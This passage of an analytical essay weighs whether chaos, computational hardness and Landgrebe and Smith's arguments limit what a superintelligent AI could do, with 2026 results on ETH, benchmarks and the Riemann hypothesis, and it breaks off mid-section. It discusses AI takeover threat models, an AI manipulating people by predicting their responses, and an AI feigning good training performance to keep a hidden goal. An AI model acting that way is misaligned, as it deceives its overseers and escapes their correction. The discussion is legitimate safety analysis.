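*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) generalizes the argument. A machine may have little room to outdo people at a task, either because it is so easy that people already do it perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. Heninger and Johnson put detailed prediction of chaotic systems in the second group. They think predicting some human behavior belongs there too, which would make it harder for a machine to manipulate people by predicting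 how they would respond to each thing it might say.

The argument is strongest against stories in which an AI plans a catastrophe through a long series of small effects. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a machine in a box that makes a remark, which changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, and so on through a chain no human could follow, until factories are building the means to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan absurd, though according to the page, few people's worries depend on it.

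### The AI chief executive

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, applied a similar idea to long-term strategy in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they think greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-term planning, because economies and societies are chaotic and people are hard to predict. Beyond some time horizon, they argue, even the most intelligent planner can do no better than simple rules of thumb.

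Barak and Edelman therefore change the contest, because people facing a scheming AI would have AI systems of their own to do short tasks whose results people can check. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and a rival run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the rival would have an overwhelming advantage. They say an AI adviser can explain how a decision would raise sales, whereas an AI chief executive with a plan too complicated to explain would have to ask for blind trust.

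Their evidence is thin. They cite test scores from men entering the Swedish army, in which future doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7, compared with 6.7 for the heads of large companies and 6.2 for mayors. They conclude that intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. But scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 for heads of the smallest firms listed to 6.7 for the largest, which suggests that intelligence still helps. AI Impacts offers another explanation for the gap, that leaders also need qualities such as charm, and few people have them all. It adds that finding good rules of thumb can take a lot of skill, and it doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

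A small advantage can also add up over many contests. If one side has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,001 independent contests, it has about a 90% chance of winning most of them. Diminishing returns protect the weaker side only if there are few contests or the remaining advantage is close to zero.

An AI could also be dangerous without superior planning. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* pointed out that an AI that acquired a long-term goal in training would have a reason to perform well, so that further training would not change the goal. That takes much less foresight than running a company for a decade.

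### What an agent can do besides predict

Heninger himself raises the main objection to his example, that some people are very good at pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They avoid the disks, where they can't predict the ball's path. Heninger nonetheless concludes that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* disputed this, and one quoted the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball. The 12-bounce limit on prediction is correct, but it doesn't put a similar limit on the score.

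The second way around the limit is to keep acting. An agent that can correct errors before they grow rarely needs long forecasts, as with the steered version of rule 30. One commenter cites fusion reactors, whose hot plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but is held in place by control systems that are fast and not very sophisticated.

An agent can also change the system. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* cites a pendulum that stays upright when it is shaken fast enough. City planners do something similar when they design roads to keep traffic flowing. A pinball player who cared only about the score could open the machine and change the number on the display.

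Methods for controlling a chaotic system need continuing access to it. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* noted that control over such a system ends once the controller loses contact with it, and that other agents who watch it more closely can undo a small push. AI Impacts says that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods daily. Chaos therefore gives people some protection against a machine that gets one brief chance to act, but much less against one that they have connected to many other systems and left running.

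### How much room is left

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made planning useless, people could not plan either, yet they do. To show that a machine could not do much better than people, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. They had not done so in weather forecasting. AI models found enough in records available to everyone to add about a day to hurricane forecasts, although the atmosphere was as chaotic as ever.

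A gain of one day is also modest, and the limit on prediction varies enormously between subjects. The weather figures below come from Kieu (2024), *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, and those for the brain and the Earth's mantle come from AI Impacts.

| What someone wants to predict | Rough horizon |
|---|---|
| The exact activity of a particular brain | A second at most |
| Local rain | 1 to 2 days |
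| A tropical cyclone's strength after its peak | 1 to 3 days |
| Large-scale pressure patterns | About 2 weeks |
| Movement in the Earth's mantle | Probably more than 100,000 years |

Knowing that weather can be predicted only so far ahead doesn't tell us how close human forecasters are to that limit. Google DeepMind's model clearly beat the official forecasts of where storms would go but only matched them on strength. Forecasts of strength may already be closer to the limit of what is possible, or the model may have learned from data too coarse to show the core of a storm.

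Markets differ from the weather because traders who spot a pattern act on it and so tend to erase it. In markets, a machine would gain less from predicting far ahead than from predicting slightly further ahead than everyone else. Meteorologists can measure such a lead in hours because every forecast can be checked on a set date. Company strategy and political persuasion have no comparable record, so Barak and Edelman's claim that people are already near the limit in those fields is still a guess.

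## Hard computational problems as a limit on intelligence

Some problems cannot be solved in practice, even with perfect data and a method that is certain to work, because the method takes too long. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly such running times grow as problems get larger, and some critics of the warning about AI have used it to argue that a much greater intelligence would achieve only a little more than we do.

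### Quick to check, slow to solve

The standard example is a puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explained it to readers of China Science Daily using switches. Each rule on a list names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting obeys every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

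Checking a proposed answer is easy. With 300 switches and 1,200 rules, it means looking at a switch at most 3,600 times. The problem therefore belongs to the class NP, which contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the problems that a computer can *solve* that quickly. Every problem in P is in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most researchers think they differ, but nobody has proved it.

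3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT puzzle. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore solve everything in NP quickly, including many problems in scheduling and chip design, as well as Bostrom's example of searching for a proof of a given length.

These classes describe worst-case hardness, meaning how the time needed to solve the hardest instances of a problem grows with their size. Many instances are easy. For example, if no switch appears in more than one rule, anyone can solve the puzzle by taking the rules one at a time.

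### What a thousand times more computing buys

Suppose a computer has just enough time to solve the hardest instances of size 100. The table gives the largest size it could solve in the same time with more computing power.

| Running time | 1,000 times the computing | 1,000,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| *n*³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^√*n* | 399 | 896 |
| 1.3^*n* | 126 | 153 |
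| 2^*n* | 110 | 120 |

If an algorithm's running time is 1.3^*n*, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only log 1000 / log 1.3 ≈ 26 to the size *n* of the largest problem it can solve in a given time. If the running time is 2^√*n*, the same increase can raise *n* from 100 to about 400, because it adds about 10 to √*n*. The 1.3^*n* figure is close to the best guarantee known for 3-SAT before October 2026, which was about 1.31^*n*. The 2^√*n* figure is only an illustration, since nobody has a method that fast for 3-SAT.

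The objection is that the problems that matter belong in the bottom rows. If planning a campaign or designing a better mind takes exponential time, a machine with a million times our computing power would handle problems only about 50% larger than the ones we handle, and its plans would be only slightly better than ours. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out this argument step by step in order to attack it, and quotes two people who made versions of it. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that people who work at the edge of hard mathematical problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. The commentator Ramez Naam applied the idea to self-improvement.

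Naam's version is more precise. In a model that one of his readers graphed, a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A mind of intelligence *I* can then build one of intelligence 2√*I*. Successive minds have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. If difficulty instead doubles with each extra unit of intelligence, the next mind has intelligence 2 + log₂ *I*, and the series again never passes 4, so neither case produces an explosion.

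Gwern objects that this holds the amount of computing fixed, when an AI could acquire more. How much that would help depends on which curve is right. With 1,000 times the computing, the ceiling rises from 4 to 4,000 in the first version, but only to about 16 in the second. Exponential difficulty would strongly limit an AI's gains, but nobody knows how the difficulty of designing minds grows. Like Felten, Gwern adds that an intelligence need not be unlimited to exceed ours. Even Naam's ceiling of 4 is four times the intelligence of the team that started the process, if a single number can measure intelligence.

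The table leaves out the gains from finding a better method. A solver who replaces a method that takes 2^*n* steps with one that takes 1.3^*n* can go from problems of size 100 to size 264 on the same machine. Matching that with hardware alone would take 2^164 times as much computing. Intelligence presumably helps in finding better methods, so treating it as extra processor speed understates its usefulness.

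### Gwern's reply

Gwern mainly objects that worst-case results apply to a solver that must find the exact best answer to every possible instance, which few people need. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is hard in the worst case, yet researchers have found the exact shortest route through one set of 85,900 locations. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company doesn't need that last fraction of a percent, which can take an enormous amount of computing to eliminate.

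The gap between typical and worst cases is just as wide for puzzles like 3-SAT. Gwern cites a program that plans airport traffic by solving a logic puzzle with 1.46 million variables and more than 141 million rules. With a running time of 1.3^*n*, where *n* is the number of variables, the number of steps would have about 166,000 digits. The puzzle came from a real kind of task and had a great deal of structure, which the solver exploited. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, tell their students that solvers often do very well in practice but still take exponential time on some practical instances. A planner can't always tell in advance whether an instance will be one of these.

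People can also change the problem, as with the steered version of rule 30. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly by sight does well once somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

Gwern also replies that if P and NP differ, human brains are subject to the limit too. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who writes that to defeat humanity, robots would need only better imperfect rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Complexity theory doesn't measure how good our rules of thumb are, because it is designed to leave out differences in speed between machines and describe only how running time grows with the size of the problem.

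Gwern argues that small advantages can decide contests. By his estimate, a leading 2016 chess program would win about 94% of single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping firm whose routes are 1 or 2% more efficient has a large edge over rivals whose profit margins are only a few percent.

This part of the reply applies less generally than the rest. A slight edge decides a chess match because the loser gets nothing and the game rewards little besides skill at chess. But an AI that forecasts demand 1% better than its rivals may earn more money without gaining any control over them. Gwern concedes that anyone who wants to set a limit on AI has to trace how better performance on particular tasks leads to economic or military results. Presumably the same applies to anyone who denies a limit, and he has not traced this either.

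The objection is strongest in cryptography. Cryptographers choose problems that seem to be hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and an approximate answer is useless because a key with one wrong digit usually doesn't work. An intelligent machine might fail to break such a code by attacking it directly. Gwern replies that spies rarely attack codes this way. Documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency describe stolen keys, intercepted computers and weakened software, all of which avoid the hard problem without solving it.

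### Go and protein folding

Two of AI's best-known successes were on problems that theorists had classed as very hard, but in both cases the hardness result applies to a more general problem than the one the machine solved.

The general problem of Go is to decide, for any position on a board of any size, whether the player to move can force a win. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that under the Japanese rules on repeated positions, this problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve in exponential time. So even if P equals NP, every method of solving it must, on some positions, take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the board's width.

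In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Both AlphaGo and Lee chose moves that tended to lead to wins. Neither worked out which player could force a win, which no computer can yet do on the standard 19-by-19 board. Robson's theorem applied equally to both, and nobody could have inferred from it that play so much better than that of humans was possible. Gwern notes that Myhrvold had listed chess and Go among AI's successes in the same passage where he argued that computational hardness would protect people's work.

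The best-known proofs that protein folding is hard concern a simplified model, which treats a protein as a string of beads, some of which repel water. The task is to fold the string onto a cubic grid so that as many of the water-repelling beads as possible are neighbors. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold for any given string is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem on which extra computing power helps little.

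AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments in a 2020 contest. It was trained on the known structures of natural proteins, which are far from a random selection of strings. Cells need proteins that fold the same way each time, usually within seconds or minutes, so evolution had already eliminated most of the sequences that would be hard to fold. The proof about arbitrary strings still holds, but it had little bearing on the proteins biologists wanted to understand.

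### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P versus NP is a coarse question, because a problem outside P might still take much less than exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a sharper assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a fixed number *c* greater than zero such that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* variables. Trying every setting corresponds to *c* = 1, and researchers have found methods that lower the exponent to about 0.39*n*, but if ETH is true, they cannot bring that multiplier arbitrarily close to zero.

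On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (fragments of text) in the process. Both companies had proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Both algorithms also count all the settings that obey the rules, which is a harder problem than refuting ETH requires them to solve.

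Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the puzzle's size, it is

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)),

where the O stands for an unstated constant multiple. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any *c* one cares to name. That is all a refutation needs. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Even if the unstated constant were 1, the exponent would not drop below the old 0.39*n* until the puzzle had about 2^560 variables, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms.

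The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its main algorithm tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does the same up to 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the rules). For counting solutions to puzzles with one clause per variable, Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, lowered the size at which Anthropic's method starts to outperform the best earlier ones from about 2^33,858 clauses to 2^420. He also proved that a broad class of algorithms, including Anthropic's, offers no gain on general 3-SAT below roughly 2^6,000 variables. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), concludes that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers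 engineers already use.

The refutation matters much more to theory. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a bolder assumption about puzzles with longer rules, is also false, because it implies ETH. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that hundreds of other problems have no faster solution, and those arguments now start from a false premise. Some of these problems also gain new algorithms. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended the saving to any problem whose solutions a Turing machine can check in *t* steps, with *t* replacing *n* in the formula. However, the saving can be lost when a problem is rewritten as a logic puzzle. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must be a connected network. The natural way to rewrite these uses about *n* log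 *n* variables, and the extra factor of log *n* more than cancels the saving.

Most of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved that a hypothesis from 1990 is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1 − ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, because their exponent, *n* log log *n* / √log *n*, eventually exceeds *n*^0.99 or any other fixed power of *n* below 1. If the hypothesis is true, solving 3-SAT in 2^√*n* steps, as in that row of the table, is still impossible, and so is solving it in 2^(*n*^0.99). The argument that hard puzzles would stop a superintelligence can therefore still be made with almost the same numbers.

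### Assumed limits and proved ones

Complexity theorists knew that ETH was a guess. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like its strong version, though he didn't expect computer scientists to disprove them soon. Gasarch listed his reasons for believing several such conjectures in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (November 2026). The first was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he said was worth noting but was not mathematical evidence. Those failures depend partly on the abilities of human researchers, so they are an especially weak reason to think that a different kind of mind would fail too.

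The other assumed limits are not necessarily about to fall. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow believes that settling it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. AI has also proved some suspected limits. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) describes how OpenAI first found a way to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, then proved that no arithmetic circuit, a method built only from operations such as addition and multiplication, can get the exponent below 2.25. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for such circuits, are different.

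Fortnow argued in 2022 that machine learning was bringing many of the practical benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptography. If P equaled NP and we had a fast enough algorithm for NP problems, a computer could find any proof that was not too long. AI models now find important proofs without such an algorithm. Fortnow admits he did not imagine this in 2022, and he is running out of practical problems, apart from breaking codes, that still seem to require P = NP.

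In an essay of 30 January 2026, Wolfram studied P versus NP by experiment. He ran all the Turing machines of a given small size and compared how fast they compute the same function. The fastest time found is a definite limit for machines of that size, and it doesn't rely on a conjecture. A larger machine might still be faster, and exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as size increases. With two tape symbols, there are 4,096 machines with two states, about 3 million with three, 4.3 billion with four and 10 trillion with five. P versus NP covers machines of every size, so no search of this kind can answer it.

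Such a search also has to deal with machines that never stop, and no discovery will provide a general way to detect them. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. If some program *H* could, a programmer could use it to write another program, *D*, which reads the text of any program, uses *H* to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* would halt if *H* predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if *H* predicted that it would halt, so *H* would be wrong in both cases.

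This proof applies to every AI, however intelligent, because *H* could be any program. But it rules out only a program that is always right about whether programs halt. An AI could still be right about nearly all the programs it encounters, including many that would baffle every human programmer.

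## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that general AI is mathematically impossible

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible for mathematical reasons that better hardware or more data could never overcome. They mean impossible in the same sense as a program that solves the halting problem, which Turing proved cannot exist. Their paper *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dated 9 October 2026, defends the claim against the progress AI has made since the book came out.

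Landgrebe founded a company that sells AI to insurers and other businesses, and he and Smith both expect systems built for narrow purposes to keep improving industry. But they think no machine will ever match the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person.

### Minds as complex systems

The book's argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
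2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex, as opposed to merely complicated, if it takes in energy, gains and loses parts, changes with its surroundings and behaves chaotically, as organisms and the weather do. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behavior can be captured in equations. A computer is a logic system and can run only the models that people or training procedures give it.

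In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barrier would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath."

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

The 2026 paper puts most of the weight on one property of complex systems, that they are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. In symbols, for a quantity *X* that changes with time *t*,

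lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*],

where the left side is the average over one run and E[*X*] is the average over all possible runs. Throwing dice is ergodic. One person who throws a die a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who throw once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. Four results are equally likely after two rounds:

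| Two rounds | Wealth, starting from $100 |
|---|---|
| Win, win | $225 |
| Win, lose | $90 |
| Lose, win | $90 |
| Lose, lose | $36 |
| Average | $110.25 |

Average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, yet three of the four players have lost money. Over many rounds, a player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, or a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, average wealth is more than $13,000 because a few players have won enormous amounts, but about 86% of players have less than they started with, and the median player has 52 cents.

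### From the gamble to training data

A system that learns from examples adjusts itself to make its average error on them small:

average error = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*),

where *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to example *x*, *y* is the right answer, ℓ measures how far apart they are, and the sum runs over *n* examples. A small average error promises good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and no sample of past behavior is adequate. A system could do superbly in training and on tests and still fail when something new happens.

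Changes in distribution are a weakness of machine learning, but they don't follow from non-ergodicity. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin once and then writes down that same result every day. Any one record is all heads or all tails, while about half of the entries across many records are heads, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet anyone who sees one entry can predict every later entry in that record. If he instead tosses the coin again each day, the process is ergodic and nobody can predict the next entry. The gamble is also easy to learn. Someone who watched a few dozen rounds could work out both multipliers and roughly how often each occurs, and would know not to play.

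Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the gamble doesn't generalize to real complex systems, because those systems lack its regularity. Their case therefore depends on a stronger claim, that such systems have too few lasting patterns for a machine to learn from. Weather is a counterexample. It is a complex system by their definition, yet networks trained on 40 years of past weather now predict the paths of new hurricanes better than earlier models did. The networks cannot forecast far ahead, but the patterns they learned from past data did apply to later storms.

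People, too, can learn only from the past. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. This describes the ability but doesn't explain it. They also hold that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so at least one physical mechanism copes with a non-ergodic world without a complete mathematical model of it. They would need to show why no computer could do the same.

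Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book for the journal *Dialectica*, doubts that individuals really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and notes that computer models, though imperfect, may be our best tools for coping with hurricanes. He argues that if flawed approximations are enough for coping, machines can have them too, and if they are not enough, people can't cope either, so coping cannot be what separates us from machines.

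A defender could say that a person keeps learning for life, while a trained model stays fixed once a company releases it. This describes many current systems well, and Kelly also lists continuous learning as the ingredient that AI lacks. But developers choose to fix the model, and ergodicity doesn't prevent them from training it further. Simon adds that training is itself non-ergodic, since a network can get stuck in one of many possible solutions depending on where it started.

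### Whether intelligence requires a model of the brain

The second step of the book's argument is the easiest to doubt. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes emulation from simulation. Emulating a system means reproducing its inner workings, while simulating it means getting the same results by any method. A pocket calculator simulates a clerk doing sums without reproducing the clerk's thinking. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only simulation. He cites the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we "still don't understand feathers."

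Under the book's definition, a system counts as AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds ours, or if it can handle the problems of our world about as well as we do. The second condition leaves room for a system that doesn't work like a brain. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI but reject them because, they argue, engineers cannot design any complex system, human or not. That argument again assumes that any system able to cope with the world must be complex in their sense. Kelly's claim about materials had a similar gap, because a mind unlike ours may still be as capable as ours.

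Even an engineer who wanted to build a humanlike mind would not have to copy a particular one. Simon points out that meteorologists can't predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Building something with human-level intelligence might require only that general kind of accuracy, though copying one person's mind for the sake of immortality might require the precision of a to-the-minute forecast.

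Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they argue that brains are hard to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by one of the blog's readers, mentions a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped all the connections between them but still cannot model the worm's behavior. The reviewer still thought the book based strong conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions". He observed that people often build things they don't understand, so the argument might show that *aligning* AI is impossible, rather than building it. Nobody can formally guarantee that an intelligent system is safe if complex systems cannot be modeled. Wolfram's irreducibility has the same implication for safety.

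Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an earlier version of the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They reasoned that AGI is impossible because it requires emulating human dialogue, which no program can do because mathematics cannot model it. That argument can now be tested against chatbots, which hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reply that machines only partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But the comparison works against them, because a program that predicts a good next sentence has produced that sentence, while a forecast of rain does not produce rain. The program may not understand the sentence in the sense they intend, but a machine could be very capable without such understanding.

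### What kind of impossibility this is

The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport objects that such a machine would break known physical laws, while nobody has found a law that AGI would break. Landgrebe and Smith survey the existing methods of modeling and argue that each one fails on complex systems, whereas Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program could solve the halting problem. The survey shows at most that no *known* mathematics is sufficient. To rule out new mathematics, they cite the pessimism of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, which is a reason for doubt but not a proof.

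According to Simon, Landgrebe and Smith want a model whose predictions are accurate enough for the task, so Rapaport goes too far when he says that they demand a perfect one. This makes a general impossibility even harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover every task and every useful degree of accuracy.

Landgrebe and Smith retreat somewhat in their 2026 paper when they answer two theoretical objections. One uses a theorem about neural networks that two groups of mathematicians proved in 1989. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as we like, if it has enough units. So if intelligent behavior is such a function, some network approximates it. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem doesn't establish whether training would ever find that network. It also assumes a fixed function and a bounded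 range of inputs, and they think real life has neither.

The other objection uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer, in Deutsch's version a quantum one, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

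- The principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
- A simulation needs the equations and the starting state of some 10^26 interacting particles, plus their surroundings, and nobody can obtain them.
- Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of one brain and would not predict an open environment.

The answer about the starting state is convincing against anyone who plans to build AI by simulating a brain particle by particle. The last answer doesn't show that such a simulation would lack intelligence, because a living person is also one path of one brain and can't predict an open environment either. If the simulation did everything the person does, it would be as intelligent as the person.

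Landgrebe and Smith then write that simulation "in principle" is compatible with their view that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. This claim is much weaker than the book's, which was about what mathematics rules out in advance.

### Flawed and contaminated tests

AI companies point to rising benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the tests are broken and that models have often seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, on which the best models scored about 80%.

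They take their figures from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and the engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the flawed tests reject correct solutions, for example because they require a function name that the instructions never mention. This makes models look worse than they are. If no honest programmer could pass those 82 tasks, a perfect one would score about 84%.

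Contamination has the opposite effect, because scores then partly measure memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one, its written reasoning drew on notes about a later version of the software.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release, though they caution that its tasks are also harder. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because they accept incomplete fixes, so the 80.3% is not reliable either. Still, the low starting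 score evidently did not reflect a fixed limit.

Landgrebe and Smith fairly conclude that bad benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence but don't show that it is absent. They cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. The best evidence would therefore be a result that nobody had found yet, because it could not have been in the training data.

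### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Such a result came six weeks after the date on their paper, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks.

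Contamination cannot explain this, because there was no existing proof that could have leaked into the training data. The paper had predicted that machines could not cope with token sequences absent from their training material, and it made no exception for mathematics.

A defender could reply that Claude had read a great deal of mathematics and only recombined it. In an interview, Landgrebe described AI as a way of finding and using patterns in data. Shapira answers in *Insights from the Doom Debates on AI* that this description does not limit what AI can do, because solving a hard problem in astrophysics might also count as extrapolating patterns. If recombining known mathematics can settle a question that mathematicians could not answer for 167 years, it is a very powerful ability.

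Another reply is that a human was involved in the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier doesn't have this weakness, because according to the company's paper on 3-SAT, Claude found the core algorithm without human input.

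The most persuasive defense comes from the book's discussion of AlphaGo. Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can outperform people in "completely rule-determined" settings such as board games. Lean is such a setting, because fixed rules determine whether each step of a proof is valid. On this view, the Riemann proof is a major success for narrow AI, while general intelligence means handling situations without fixed rules, such as calming a frightened child. METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks fits this view.

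But this defense narrows their claim to open-ended practical and social life. The book described the exception as covering confined settings with few dimensions, and research mathematics is hard to describe that way. The exception would now have to include much of mathematics and probably much of programming, where computers can also check many answers. Landgrebe and Smith propose testing the remaining claim with constantly renewed tasks that no model has seen, and they expect machines to fail. They also acknowledge that models already achieve "measurable, if more modest" results on tests that resist contamination, which is hard to reconcile with a proof that such success is impossible.

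## Whether danger requires a single scale of intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to keep failing in situations that have no fixed rules. A machine with that weakness could still write software, find security holes and make money. Several writers who worry about AI argue that abilities like these could make a machine dangerous, whether or not all minds can be ranked on one scale. In a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's blog, Felten argues that a machine could surpass people on every dimension at once, but other versions of the argument assume much less.

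### An explosion in one capacity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with Good's argument in its usual form, assuming a measure that gives every system an intelligence value. He then restates it for readers who think no such measure exists. The new version has three requirements:

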